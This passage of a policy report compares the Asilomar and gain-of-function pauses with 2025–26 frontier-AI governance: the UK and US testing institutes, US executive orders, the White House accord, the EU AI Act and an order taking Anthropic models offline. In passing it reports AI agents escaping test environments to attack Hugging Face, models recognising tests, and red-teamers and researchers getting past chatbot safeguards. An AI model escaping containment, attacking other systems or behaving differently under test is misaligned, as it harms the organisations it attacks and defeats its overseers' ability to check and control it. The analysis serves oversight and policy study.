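The board's technical conclusions were close to NIH's, so the seven months probably added little safety. But they helped produce agreement. The council had split 5–4 over the halt, yet it voted unanimously for the new law, and even Vellucci supported it, according to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay*. A 50th-anniversary article in Cambridge Day credits the debate with leading to the biotechnology boom in the city's Kendall Square. Clear rules may have reassured investors, but companies already had a strong reason to settle near Harvard and MIT.

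### Criticisms of Asilomar

Critics objected that scientists had judged their own field. Most of the people at Asilomar did this kind of research or hoped to, while laboratory technicians and nearby residents had little say. Defenders answer that the scientists acted against their own interest by restricting themselves, and that hardly anyone else understood the techniques. Expertise is a good reason to let scientists estimate a hazard, but a weaker reason to let them decide how much of it the public should accept. The government partly conceded this in 1978, when it added more members from outside the field to the NIH committee.

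The organisers also left out ethics and security, including the genetic alteration of human beings and the use of the techniques in weapons. Berg later replied that they left out the ethical questions deliberately, because time was short, such uses were still speculative, and laboratory safety was urgent. The narrow agenda probably helped them agree in four days, but it left a serious gap in security. The Soviet Union was secretly expanding its biological weapons programme at the time, and an agreement about laboratory safety could not restrain it.

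James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to think the alarm had been needless. The absence of known harm doesn't prove him right, because the precautions may have prevented harm. But NIH went on relaxing the guidelines without disaster, which suggests the early fears were exaggerated. Even so, delaying two types of experiment for seven months was a small sacrifice to find out whether those fears were justified.

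### The 2014 funding pause and its review committee

Gain-of-function research alters pathogens in ways that can make them more harmful or more transmissible. Its supporters hope to predict how viruses will evolve and to prepare vaccines. In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the Obama administration paused funding for such work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The pause affected 21 projects, and NIH later exempted ten of them. The administration could only ask privately funded scientists to stop.

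An existing expert board took until May 2016 to make recommendations. The White House published guidance in January 2017, and NIH lifted the pause that December, when its parent department adopted a new review system called P3CO. Under P3CO, a department committee would examine proposals for research expected to produce especially dangerous pathogens before NIH funded the work.

By early 2023 the committee had reviewed only three projects. NIH wanted to fund the research, and its staff decided which proposals to refer to the committee, so other risky work may have gone unreviewed. NIH had also decided that coronavirus research it helped to fund in Wuhan did not fall under the rules, and that decision caused a bitter political dispute during the Covid-19 pandemic. The committee did not publish its members' names or its deliberations, so outsiders had little reason to trust it.

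In 2024 the Biden administration combined P3CO with older rules on research that people could misuse (West and Bohn, 2025, *NIH's Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research*). The combined policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025.

### The May 2025 order

On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered a new pause on dangerous gain-of-function research and gave officials 120 days to write a policy, according to the University of Minnesota's *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)*. In June NIH said it would end support for such research in certain foreign countries and suspend support for the rest at least until the new policy was in place, the University of Maine told its researchers.

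The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, was more than ten months late. It bars federal agencies from funding research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as a more transmissible pathogen, if the consequences for society could be serious. Research that merely has the potential for such an outcome needs a review by a single independent body, which should make its recommendation within 90 days. The funding agency then decides.

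Researchers must declare in writing whether their work is covered, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the "not covered" declarations. The audits address a major weakness of P3CO, under which reviewers relied entirely on what funders sent them. The body must also report publicly on its recommendations every year.

The main complaint is that the definitions are vague. Even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear they will make the rules less clear, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research* notes that the policy moves away from lists of specified pathogens, so universities must judge whether a project has a "substantial risk" of a forbidden outcome or only the potential for one. A university that judges wrongly could lose federal life sciences funding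 for up to five years, which gives it a reason to abandon useful work that might have passed review.

The American Society for Microbiology (now ASM) warns that stopping gain-of-function research would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Allen Segal, ASM's chief strategy officer, says in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead. Better laboratories would make accidents less likely but would do little to prevent the misuse of published results.

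The policy still does not ban privately funded work, which would take further legislation.

The suspension continues until agencies have issued their guidance and the review body exists. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gives the deadlines as 90 days for the body and 120 for the guidance, which would be 18 October and 17 November 2026. Another passage allows 180 days for the guidance, until mid-January 2027. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still showed no NIH guidance and described the flagged research as paused. As with Japan's reactors, projects that might pass a review must wait until the government has set up the system for reviewing them.

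### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

As in genetics in 1974, only a few organisations can do the most advanced work in AI. The largest training runs are so expensive that a handful of companies could agree to stop most of them. But anyone with the right equipment can modify an open-weight model after its release, and no small group of leaders speaks for those people.

Consent to a pause is much harder to obtain in AI than it was in genetic engineering. The heads of four leading developers agreed in September 2026 that AI development should slow, but their companies already sell the technology. A company that pauses while its competitors carry on could lose customers and investors, whereas a biologist who paused might lose a discovery to a rival.

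No public funder has as much influence over AI as NIH had over genetics. Investors and customers pay for frontier models, so a government cannot halt training by withholding grants. It could refuse to buy from developers that break its rules, but a company with large private sales might accept that loss. A binding halt would therefore need a law, and Congress has still not passed such a law for private work on dangerous pathogens.

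A regulator can grade finished AI models by risk using their test results, as Amodei proposes with his capability thresholds, but nobody can be sure before training what a model will be able to do. Isolated computer systems are a rough equivalent of physical containment, though the attack on Hugging Face showed that agents can get out of them. Biological containment would be harder to imitate, because developers have no reliable way to make a capable agent that would stop working if it escaped.

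The narrow scope of the 1974 halt would be easier to copy. Until developers agreed on better containment, a government could, for example, suspend tests in which agents practise cyberattacks on computers with a route to the internet, while allowing other training to continue. The biologists reached a temporary agreement in seven months partly because they wanted to get back to work, and AI developers would have the same incentive.

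## Government AI testing institutes: assessment without power to stop a release

The biologists of 1974 halted their riskiest experiments before the review committee existed. With frontier AI, Britain and the United States started with assessment instead. Each founded a public body to test models while companies went on training and selling them. Neither body can stop a release or force a developer to hand over a model.

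### How the two institutes began

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Its founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, argues that developers' own safety research follows no common standard of quality, and that only governments can test for national security dangers, because the work requires very sensitive knowledge. It also makes the central argument for assessing AI before restricting it, which is that governments cannot write effective rules until they understand the technology better.

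In February 2025 ministers renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would focus on the most serious risks and would not work on bias or freedom of speech, according to GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. It also gained a team to study criminal misuse.

The AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff. Its interim director was previously chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI and also advises the prime minister. Hiring from the developers makes sense because few other people know how to test these systems, but it also risks industry capture, as it did for Britain's voluntary drug committee.

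The Biden administration created the American counterpart inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department. Leading companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it and follow the administration's testing guidelines. Under Trump, the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with the president's wish that officials write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

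Although most of the leading developers are American, the American centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. The administration hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of the parent institute is now also acting director. Meanwhile, the centre stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular models perform, and in August Congress began asking why.

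In October the White House planned to bring over three of the centre's senior officials, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. A month later, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political appointees will soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

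The Atomic Energy Commission's treatment of its safeguards committee suggests that an advisory body can work close to political power if the public can read its advice. The American AI testing centre has moved closer to the White House while publishing less, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has changed its conclusions.

### What happens in a pre-release test

The two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model in late 2024, but OpenAI alone decided whether to release it. OpenAI gave them access for a limited time before release. They examined the model's abilities in cybersecurity, biology and software development, and compared it with models already in use. The American team found that o1 solved 45 per cent of 40 public cybersecurity exercises, against 35 per cent for the best of the other models. The institutes gave OpenAI their findings before the release and published a report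 afterwards, describing the results as preliminary.

Those scores are now very old. This kind of comparison shows whether a new model can do something that earlier ones could not, but it provides little evidence about whether the model is safe. To use the result in a decision, somebody has to set how much additional ability would be too much and what the developer must do about it, and the institutes had no authority to do either.

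Other tests examine a model's safeguards, the measures meant to make it refuse dangerous requests. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of the British institute's experts trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax in May 2026. The chatbot refused, and they kept looking for a way past the refusal. Developers can use such results more easily than a score, because their engineers can try to fix the weaknesses testers find.

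This seems to have worked well in at least one case. According to the encyclopedia entry *AI Security Institute*, which cites The Economist, the British institute found several serious vulnerabilities that could have helped someone develop biological weapons, and the developer fixed them before launch. We cannot say how much safer the model became without knowing which weaknesses the testers missed, but it was probably safer than the version the public would otherwise have received.

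### Why a good result can mislead

A model's test results can depend on how much the testers spend. In July 2026 the British institute warned that any estimate of a model's cyber risk should be read alongside the computing budget behind it, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). An agent that fails a task on a small budget may succeed if it can work for longer or make more attempts. Low-budget tests can therefore understate what a well-funded attacker could do with the model, and the institute added that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". This puts the American centre at a disadvantage, because it has an eighth of the money to test the same models.

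Agents are harder to assess than chatbots. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by the Associated Press, says there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act, even on a task as simple as booking a flight. Older methods check only whether the agent made the right booking. An agent could do that and still make a serious mistake, which testers would see only if they read every step it took. Testers would have learned little from a final score about what the agents that attacked Hugging Face had done.

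Reading every step takes time, and testers have little of it before a release. When models recognise tests, testers can respond by making the tests more realistic and studying the model's internal workings, but both take longer than running a list of questions. A month may be enough to find a dangerous ability, but it is much less likely to be enough to show that none exists.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

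On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order, mainly about cybersecurity, to give the government an early look at the most capable models. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security EO One Pager* (2026) describes the concern that such models can find unknown weaknesses in software, write working attacks and carry out complex operations with little human help.

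The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up a classified benchmarking process to test what models can do in cyberspace. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026), the agencies also had to choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA runs the benchmarks, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026).

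Defining the models by their abilities avoids a problem with thresholds based on computing power, which go out of date as training becomes cheaper. Keeping the benchmarks secret also helps, because a developer can't train its model on questions it has never seen. But outsiders then can't judge whether the threshold is sensible, and a company may not know whether its own model is covered until it asks. The framework therefore invites developers to work with the government during development to find out. The benchmarks measure cyber abilities, so a model that was dangerous only because of its knowledge of biology might fall below the threshold.

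Developers of covered models can then give the government access for up to 30 days. Accounts differ on when this period comes. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) places it before the developer shares the model with other "trusted partners", such as companies that will use it to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure, while some press reports place it before the public release. If BGR is right, officials may see a model well before the public does, which would leave more time to fix problems, but they may also be testing an earlier version than the one that is released.

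Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the signed text almost identical to a draft leaked in May, but with a very different time limit. The draft gave the government up to 90 days, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14. The final version also included the commerce secretary, whose department contains the American testing centre.

Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* points out that nothing in the order may authorise compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits, which rules out the "FDA for AI" to which some officials had earlier compared the planned system. A company can decline to take part, or take part and ignore the testers' findings. The clause limits only what officials can do under this order. Congress could still pass a licensing law, and ten days after the signing the government used its export-control powers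 to take two Anthropic models offline.

The order set a deadline of 1 August for the framework, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). Officials met it, which is impressive for a new arrangement among several agencies. Three days later they briefed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, with no plan to publish the details (SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026)). Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* noted that a company that missed the briefing would have to decide whether to join a scheme it had not read. Secrecy protects the tests, but it is hard to justify for the rules about access and deadlines.

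### The White House accord

The next step was the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which gave the government even less to do. Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Its text leaves open turning the measures into law later.

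Each company promised four layers of checks:

- controls that monitor its models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical dangers
- an internal team to make sure the controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of its board, which receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems

Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord provides for neither a government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method. The companies will meet to develop standards themselves. This delegates more than the FAA did to Boeing, because the companies choose the standards as well as the people who check compliance.

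The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that claims about AI safety still rest on tests by developers or by evaluators they have selected. It proposes an independent clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators. Evaluators would lose their main reason to be lenient if developers no longer chose or paid them, but the clearinghouse could not force a developer to give them access to a model.

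On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton leads it with three other officials, and it has no statutory authority (Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026)). It will consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure companies and AI developers, among others (Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026)). Later that month, Gold's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026) reported that the force had adopted a charter. Its report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due within 120 days (Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026)), which would be about the start of February 2027.

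The force and the signatories met on 3 December and agreed on a timetable, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor, and to announce how it will monitor its models to prevent them from getting into other systems unexpectedly. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then.

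Nine weeks after the signing, the companies were still setting dates to put the checks in place. That isn't slow for a large organisation, and a public deadline at least gives journalists and legislators something to ask about. But in November the Associated Press found that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. If a company misses a date, the White House can complain, but the accord gives it no stronger remedy.

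The accord also leaves the American testing centre without a clear job. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology organisation, asks what government testing is for if the largest companies are building their own evaluation systems and hiring outsiders. The British founding document offers a reasonable answer for threats such as biological weapons, where private auditors may lack the secret information they need. A public body could also check the auditors by repeating a sample of their tests, as FAA staff do with some manufacturers' tests. The centre would need more money and guaranteed access to do either job well.

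### Whether voluntary access was worth having

Defenders of the institutes can reply that voluntary access came years before any law could have provided it. Britain had an institute in 2023, when few legislators understood what a frontier model was. A statute written then might have listed the wrong tests or covered the wrong models. By 2026, Congress had still not put the American centre into law, so a government that had waited for a statute might have had no testers when models became dangerous enough to need testing.

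This is a strong argument for starting with voluntary testing. The institutes have trained staff to test models, and any future regulator would need such staff from its first day. The British institute has also built Inspect, an open-source platform that companies, governments and universities can use to run standard safety tests. Shared tools make it easier to compare results between models and will remain useful whatever the law eventually requires.

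The argument is weaker as a reason to keep relying on developers' consent. A developer is most likely to cooperate when it expects a good result or an easy fix. Its consent matters most when it has spent heavily on a model, a competitor is about to release its own, and the testers find something that would take months to fix. The company could then shorten the testers' access, dispute their finding or release the model anyway. The FAA's estimate of further 737 MAX crashes made little difference, even though the agency had the power to ground the fleet. A testing institute has less power, since it can only give its estimate to the company.

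Companies obeyed Britain's voluntary drug committee because they feared legislation and bad publicity. AI developers dealing with the American centre have less reason to fear either, because the president has publicly preferred "self-policing" and the centre no longer publishes its reports. Publication is the main way a body without a veto can put pressure on a company, and the centre could easily resume it. It could publish which models it had tested, for how long, and whether the developer had fixed what it found, while keeping dangerous technical details secret.

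### Attempts to put testing into law

On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill by the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte that would give the American centre a statutory basis. The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called this "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre would need. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the limit on how many technical experts the centre could hire, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

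Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reported on 24 November that House Republicans hoped, before Democrats take over on 3 January, to pass a bill that would restore the larger figure, giving the centre $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. Obernolte had also drafted a broader framework with the Democrat Lori Trahan that would override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026).

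Putting the centre into law would make it harder to abolish or underfund, and ten times its present budget would pay for much better tests. But legal status would not by itself give the centre power over a release. If Congress overrode state laws in the same bill, developers might have fewer binding duties than before, and they could still ignore the centre's advice.

The American AI Security Act, which the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would make testing compulsory but assign it to the NSA. Developers would have to submit covered models, along with information about their training and safety tests, before release and again after substantial changes. The table compares the bill's terms, as reported in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, with the two voluntary schemes.

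| | June order | September accord | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Government agencies | The company and an auditor it hires | The NSA |
| Must developers take part? | No | No, though six companies have signed | Yes, for covered models |
| Time for review | Up to 30 days | No fixed period | 30 days, with a possible 30 more |
| After a bad finding | The developer decides what to do | A board committee sees that the company fixes the problem | The developer must generally carry out the NSA's recommendations before release |

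The bill would come close to approval regulation, except that a developer could release its model if the government did not finish the review in time. Before 1962, new drugs in the United States were approved by default in much the same way. The deadline would protect companies from a regulator that never decides, but a developer might gain by answering the testers' questions slowly. Congress could reduce that risk by starting the review period only when the developer had supplied everything the testers needed.

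## The European Union's AI Act: early bans on some uses, documentation for frontier models

The American AI Security Act is still only a bill, but the European Union already has a binding law that covers frontier models. Its AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, took a restrict-first approach to certain uses of AI, banning them before the system for enforcing the bans was ready. Its treatment of frontier models is closer to assess-first, because developers may release a model but must assess its risks and document what they find.

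The dates below come from Article 113 of the Act, as amended in July 2026.

| Date | What begins to apply | Means of enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses | Private lawsuits; the rules on penalties came six months later |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models | None for the European Commission, the EU's executive, until the following year |
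| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers over those developers | Requests for information, evaluations, restrictions and fines |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent | National authorities, the Commission and the courts |
| 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | Duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants | Mainly national authorities |

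### Why the uses came first

Legislators can describe a banned use in one sentence. Under Article 5, for example, an employer may not use AI to infer its workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer knows whether it is doing this, and an inspector can find out without new science. Legislators objected to the banned practices mainly because they violate people's rights, so there was no need to estimate how likely each was to cause an accident. And since few people depended on these uses, a mistaken ban would have done the public little harm.

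A ban on a dangerous capability is much harder to write than a ban on a use. A law could forbid models that help people make biological weapons, but somebody would have to decide how much help is too much and which test measures it. Legislators could instead have banned all models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, which is easy to state and fairly easy to check. But computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do, so this would have stopped every leading model, whether safe or dangerous.

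The ban on sexual images is harder to apply to companies that sell general-purpose systems than to the people who use them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added the ban to Article 5. A person who uses AI to make such images clearly breaks the rule. But a company that sells an image generator for other purposes breaks it only if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images and the company lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. To apply that test, an official has to judge how well the safeguards work, and the need for this kind of measurement also makes frontier models hard to regulate.

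The ban on non-consensual AI-generated nudes began to apply while the Commission was still consulting on draft guidelines about it, with comments open until 8 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover.

### How the Act treats a frontier model

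Article 51 defines a class of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", whose providers have stricter duties than those of other general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of the threshold that Salvador proposed for American certification. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the number was meant to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were developing. The Commission can change the threshold as technology improves, and it can add models below the threshold to the class.

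Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that developers are expected under the Act to know this before training ends, because large training runs take a lot of planning. A developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the computing power used, but the burden is on the developer to prove this from the model's capabilities (Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025)).

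Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build products on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. For models with systemic risk, Article 55 also requires developers to assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from cyberattack and test it, including by trying to make it misbehave. Developers of open-weight models with systemic risk have the same duties, according to the news site Arab48. For models released before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

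The Act leaves most of the detail to a Code of Practice under Article 56. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it. Its safety and security chapter calls for a framework describing how a developer manages risk in general, and a separate safety report on each model. The report explains how the developer tested the model, what risks remain and why the developer considers them acceptable. Around the time of release, the developer sends the report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

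The Act requires documentation but is not approval regulation, because the developer does not need the AI Office's permission to go ahead. Signing the code is voluntary, and the Omnibus confirms that following the code does not create a legal presumption of compliance with the Act. Companies that do not sign must show another way that they meet their duties.

A company could still write a reassuring report and work differently in practice, as thezvi suspects Anthropic of doing in California. To check, the AI Office can demand documents and further information under Article 91, and it can evaluate the model under Article 92 after consulting a board of member-state representatives. The Act also lets it bring in independent experts to do the testing. These powers give European officials a legal right to examine a model against its developer's wishes, which the British and American testing institutes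 lack.

The AI Office also has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. Its members include Yoshua Bengio and Hjalmar Wijk, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The alert must give facts and reasons, and a 2025 implementing regulation requires a simple majority of the members (31 if the panel is full) to support it.

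An alert allows the Commission to use its powers but does not oblige it to. Article 90 also doesn't require anyone to publish the alert, so the Commission could disregard its experts in private. The Atomic Energy Commission could do the same until Congress made it publish its safeguards committee's reports. Requiring each alert to be published with a reply, leaving out dangerous technical details, would make it harder to disregard the experts this way.

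If the Commission finds a problem, Article 93 lets it request that the developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer and make any resulting promises legally binding. It can order the developer to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The developer normally has at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts, though officials can shorten this in an emergency. German officials lost in court over the Biblis reactor because they had skipped a hearing of this kind.

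Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fine may deter a developer from neglecting its duties, but in an emergency the power to restrict a model matters more. Even with that power, the Act lets the company decide first whether to sell a model, which then stays on sale until the Commission has a case against it. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market (cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*).

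### Models that escape during testing

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested, and it is unclear whether the Act covers such models. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that Articles 2(8) and 3(63) exclude models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act, say this leaves Europeans "unprotected" during testing.

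The Commission disagrees. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, one of its officials said that the Commission will not apply the rules to a model under test, but that the Act does apply once the model escapes and affects the EU market. This reading is sensible given the Act's purpose but hard to derive from its text, and a developer could challenge it in court. It would also let officials punish the developer and demand changes only after the escape. They could not require a secure test environment beforehand unless some other duty applied, for instance because an earlier version of the model was already on sale. An explicit rule for dangerous tests would be safer than relying on the courts to accept the Commission's reading.

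### The first months of enforcement

The Commission's powers over frontier models began on 2 August 2026, when the unit that evaluates the models had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The British institute has more than 100 technical staff. The whole AI Office employs about 125 people, which Benifei says is nowhere near enough for the risks (The New Indian Express, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*).

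The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, but Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside testing and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data or joined informal talks about compliance. The AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, who may be the only people able to reveal that a company's safety report is false.

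*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about their agents' attacks on other organisations, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. On 6 November, the Office sent both companies further questions about how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. The scientific panel helped to write the questions, which also covered how the companies had since changed their safety practices, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

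Virkkunen said that both companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She added that companies do not always know what their own agents are doing. A company cannot report an incident it has not noticed, so the AI Office would also have to check how well developers monitor their agents.

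News reports described the requests as an investigation, but in November Virkkunen spoke of investigations as a possible next step. By early December, the Commission had not announced any fine or restriction on a frontier model, and its account of the panel's November meeting mentions no qualified alert. Four months is too short to conclude that the powers are useless. Still, an EU official told AFP, in a report published by The New Indian Express, that Europe may hesitate to use them fully against American companies because it depends on their technology. The EU also waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model after American export-control orders, so a legal right to evaluate a model may be of little use if the developer's own government blocks access.

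### What the 2026 Omnibus delayed

The Omnibus left the frontier-model duties in place but postponed those for high-risk systems. Systems used for sensitive decisions, such as hiring, must now comply by 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products, such as medical devices, must comply by 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The Omnibus cites delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities, which had made compliance costlier than expected.

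High-risk systems already on sale when the duties begin can stay on sale without meeting them, as long as their design does not change significantly. Once one unit has been lawfully sold, later units of the same model are also exempt. This gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline. Under the Omnibus, however, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. American drug law also protected products already on sale in 1962, but the FDA then reviewed whether they worked.

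The same law gave the AI Office the power to inspect companies that build AI systems on their own general-purpose models. Its officials may enter offices, copy records and seal premises, but only within the EU, and the leading American developers do much of their work elsewhere.

### Whether the Act came too late or too early

Critics who find the Act too slow can point to July 2026, when the agents attacked Hugging Face weeks before the Commission gained its enforcement powers. Developers had been under binding duties for almost a year, but no European official could yet fine them for neglecting those duties.

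In the Act's defence, a year without fines gave companies time to write their frameworks and reports, and the AI Office sent its first requests within a month of gaining its powers. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, describes the Office's supervision before August as very cooperative. The Commission's slow preparation for the end of the grace period is harder to defend. It appointed the scientific panel only in June 2026, ten months after the developers' duties began. Without any change to the Act, it could have used those ten months to recruit experts and practise evaluating models with willing developers.

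Others object that legislators acted before they had the evidence. The Omnibus largely proves them right about high-risk systems, since the EU had set a date for detailed duties before the standards for meeting them existed. The objection is weaker for frontier models, because their developers have to test them and report the results, which produces the evidence that legislators lacked. The Commission can also correct a badly chosen threshold without a new law. These rules also cost much less than a halt would, because developers can keep selling their models.

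More evidence also would not have settled whether to ban the first group of uses. Researchers could measure how accurately software infers a worker's emotions, but an employer that monitors its staff this way intrudes on them even if the software is accurate. Elected legislators do not need to wait for an expert body's report to decide that employers should not do this.

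## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

The United States has no law like the AI Act, but in June 2026 its government took two of the world's most capable models offline in about a day. It used a private letter to Anthropic, based on a 2018 export law.

### One model in two versions

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners, because it considered the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for general release. The partners used it to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. On 9 June the company released a newer model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, again went only to trusted partners, while Claude Fable 5 went to the public (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

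The main barrier between Fable 5's users and the abilities of Mythos was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that someone who got slightly past them would still be some way from anything dangerous. Before the launch, the American and British governments, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards. None found a "universal jailbreak", a method that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. But Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) concedes that someone will probably find one.

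### From a phone call to a shutdown

On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

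Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both versions down, citing a national security threat without giving details. Anthropic did not take them down.

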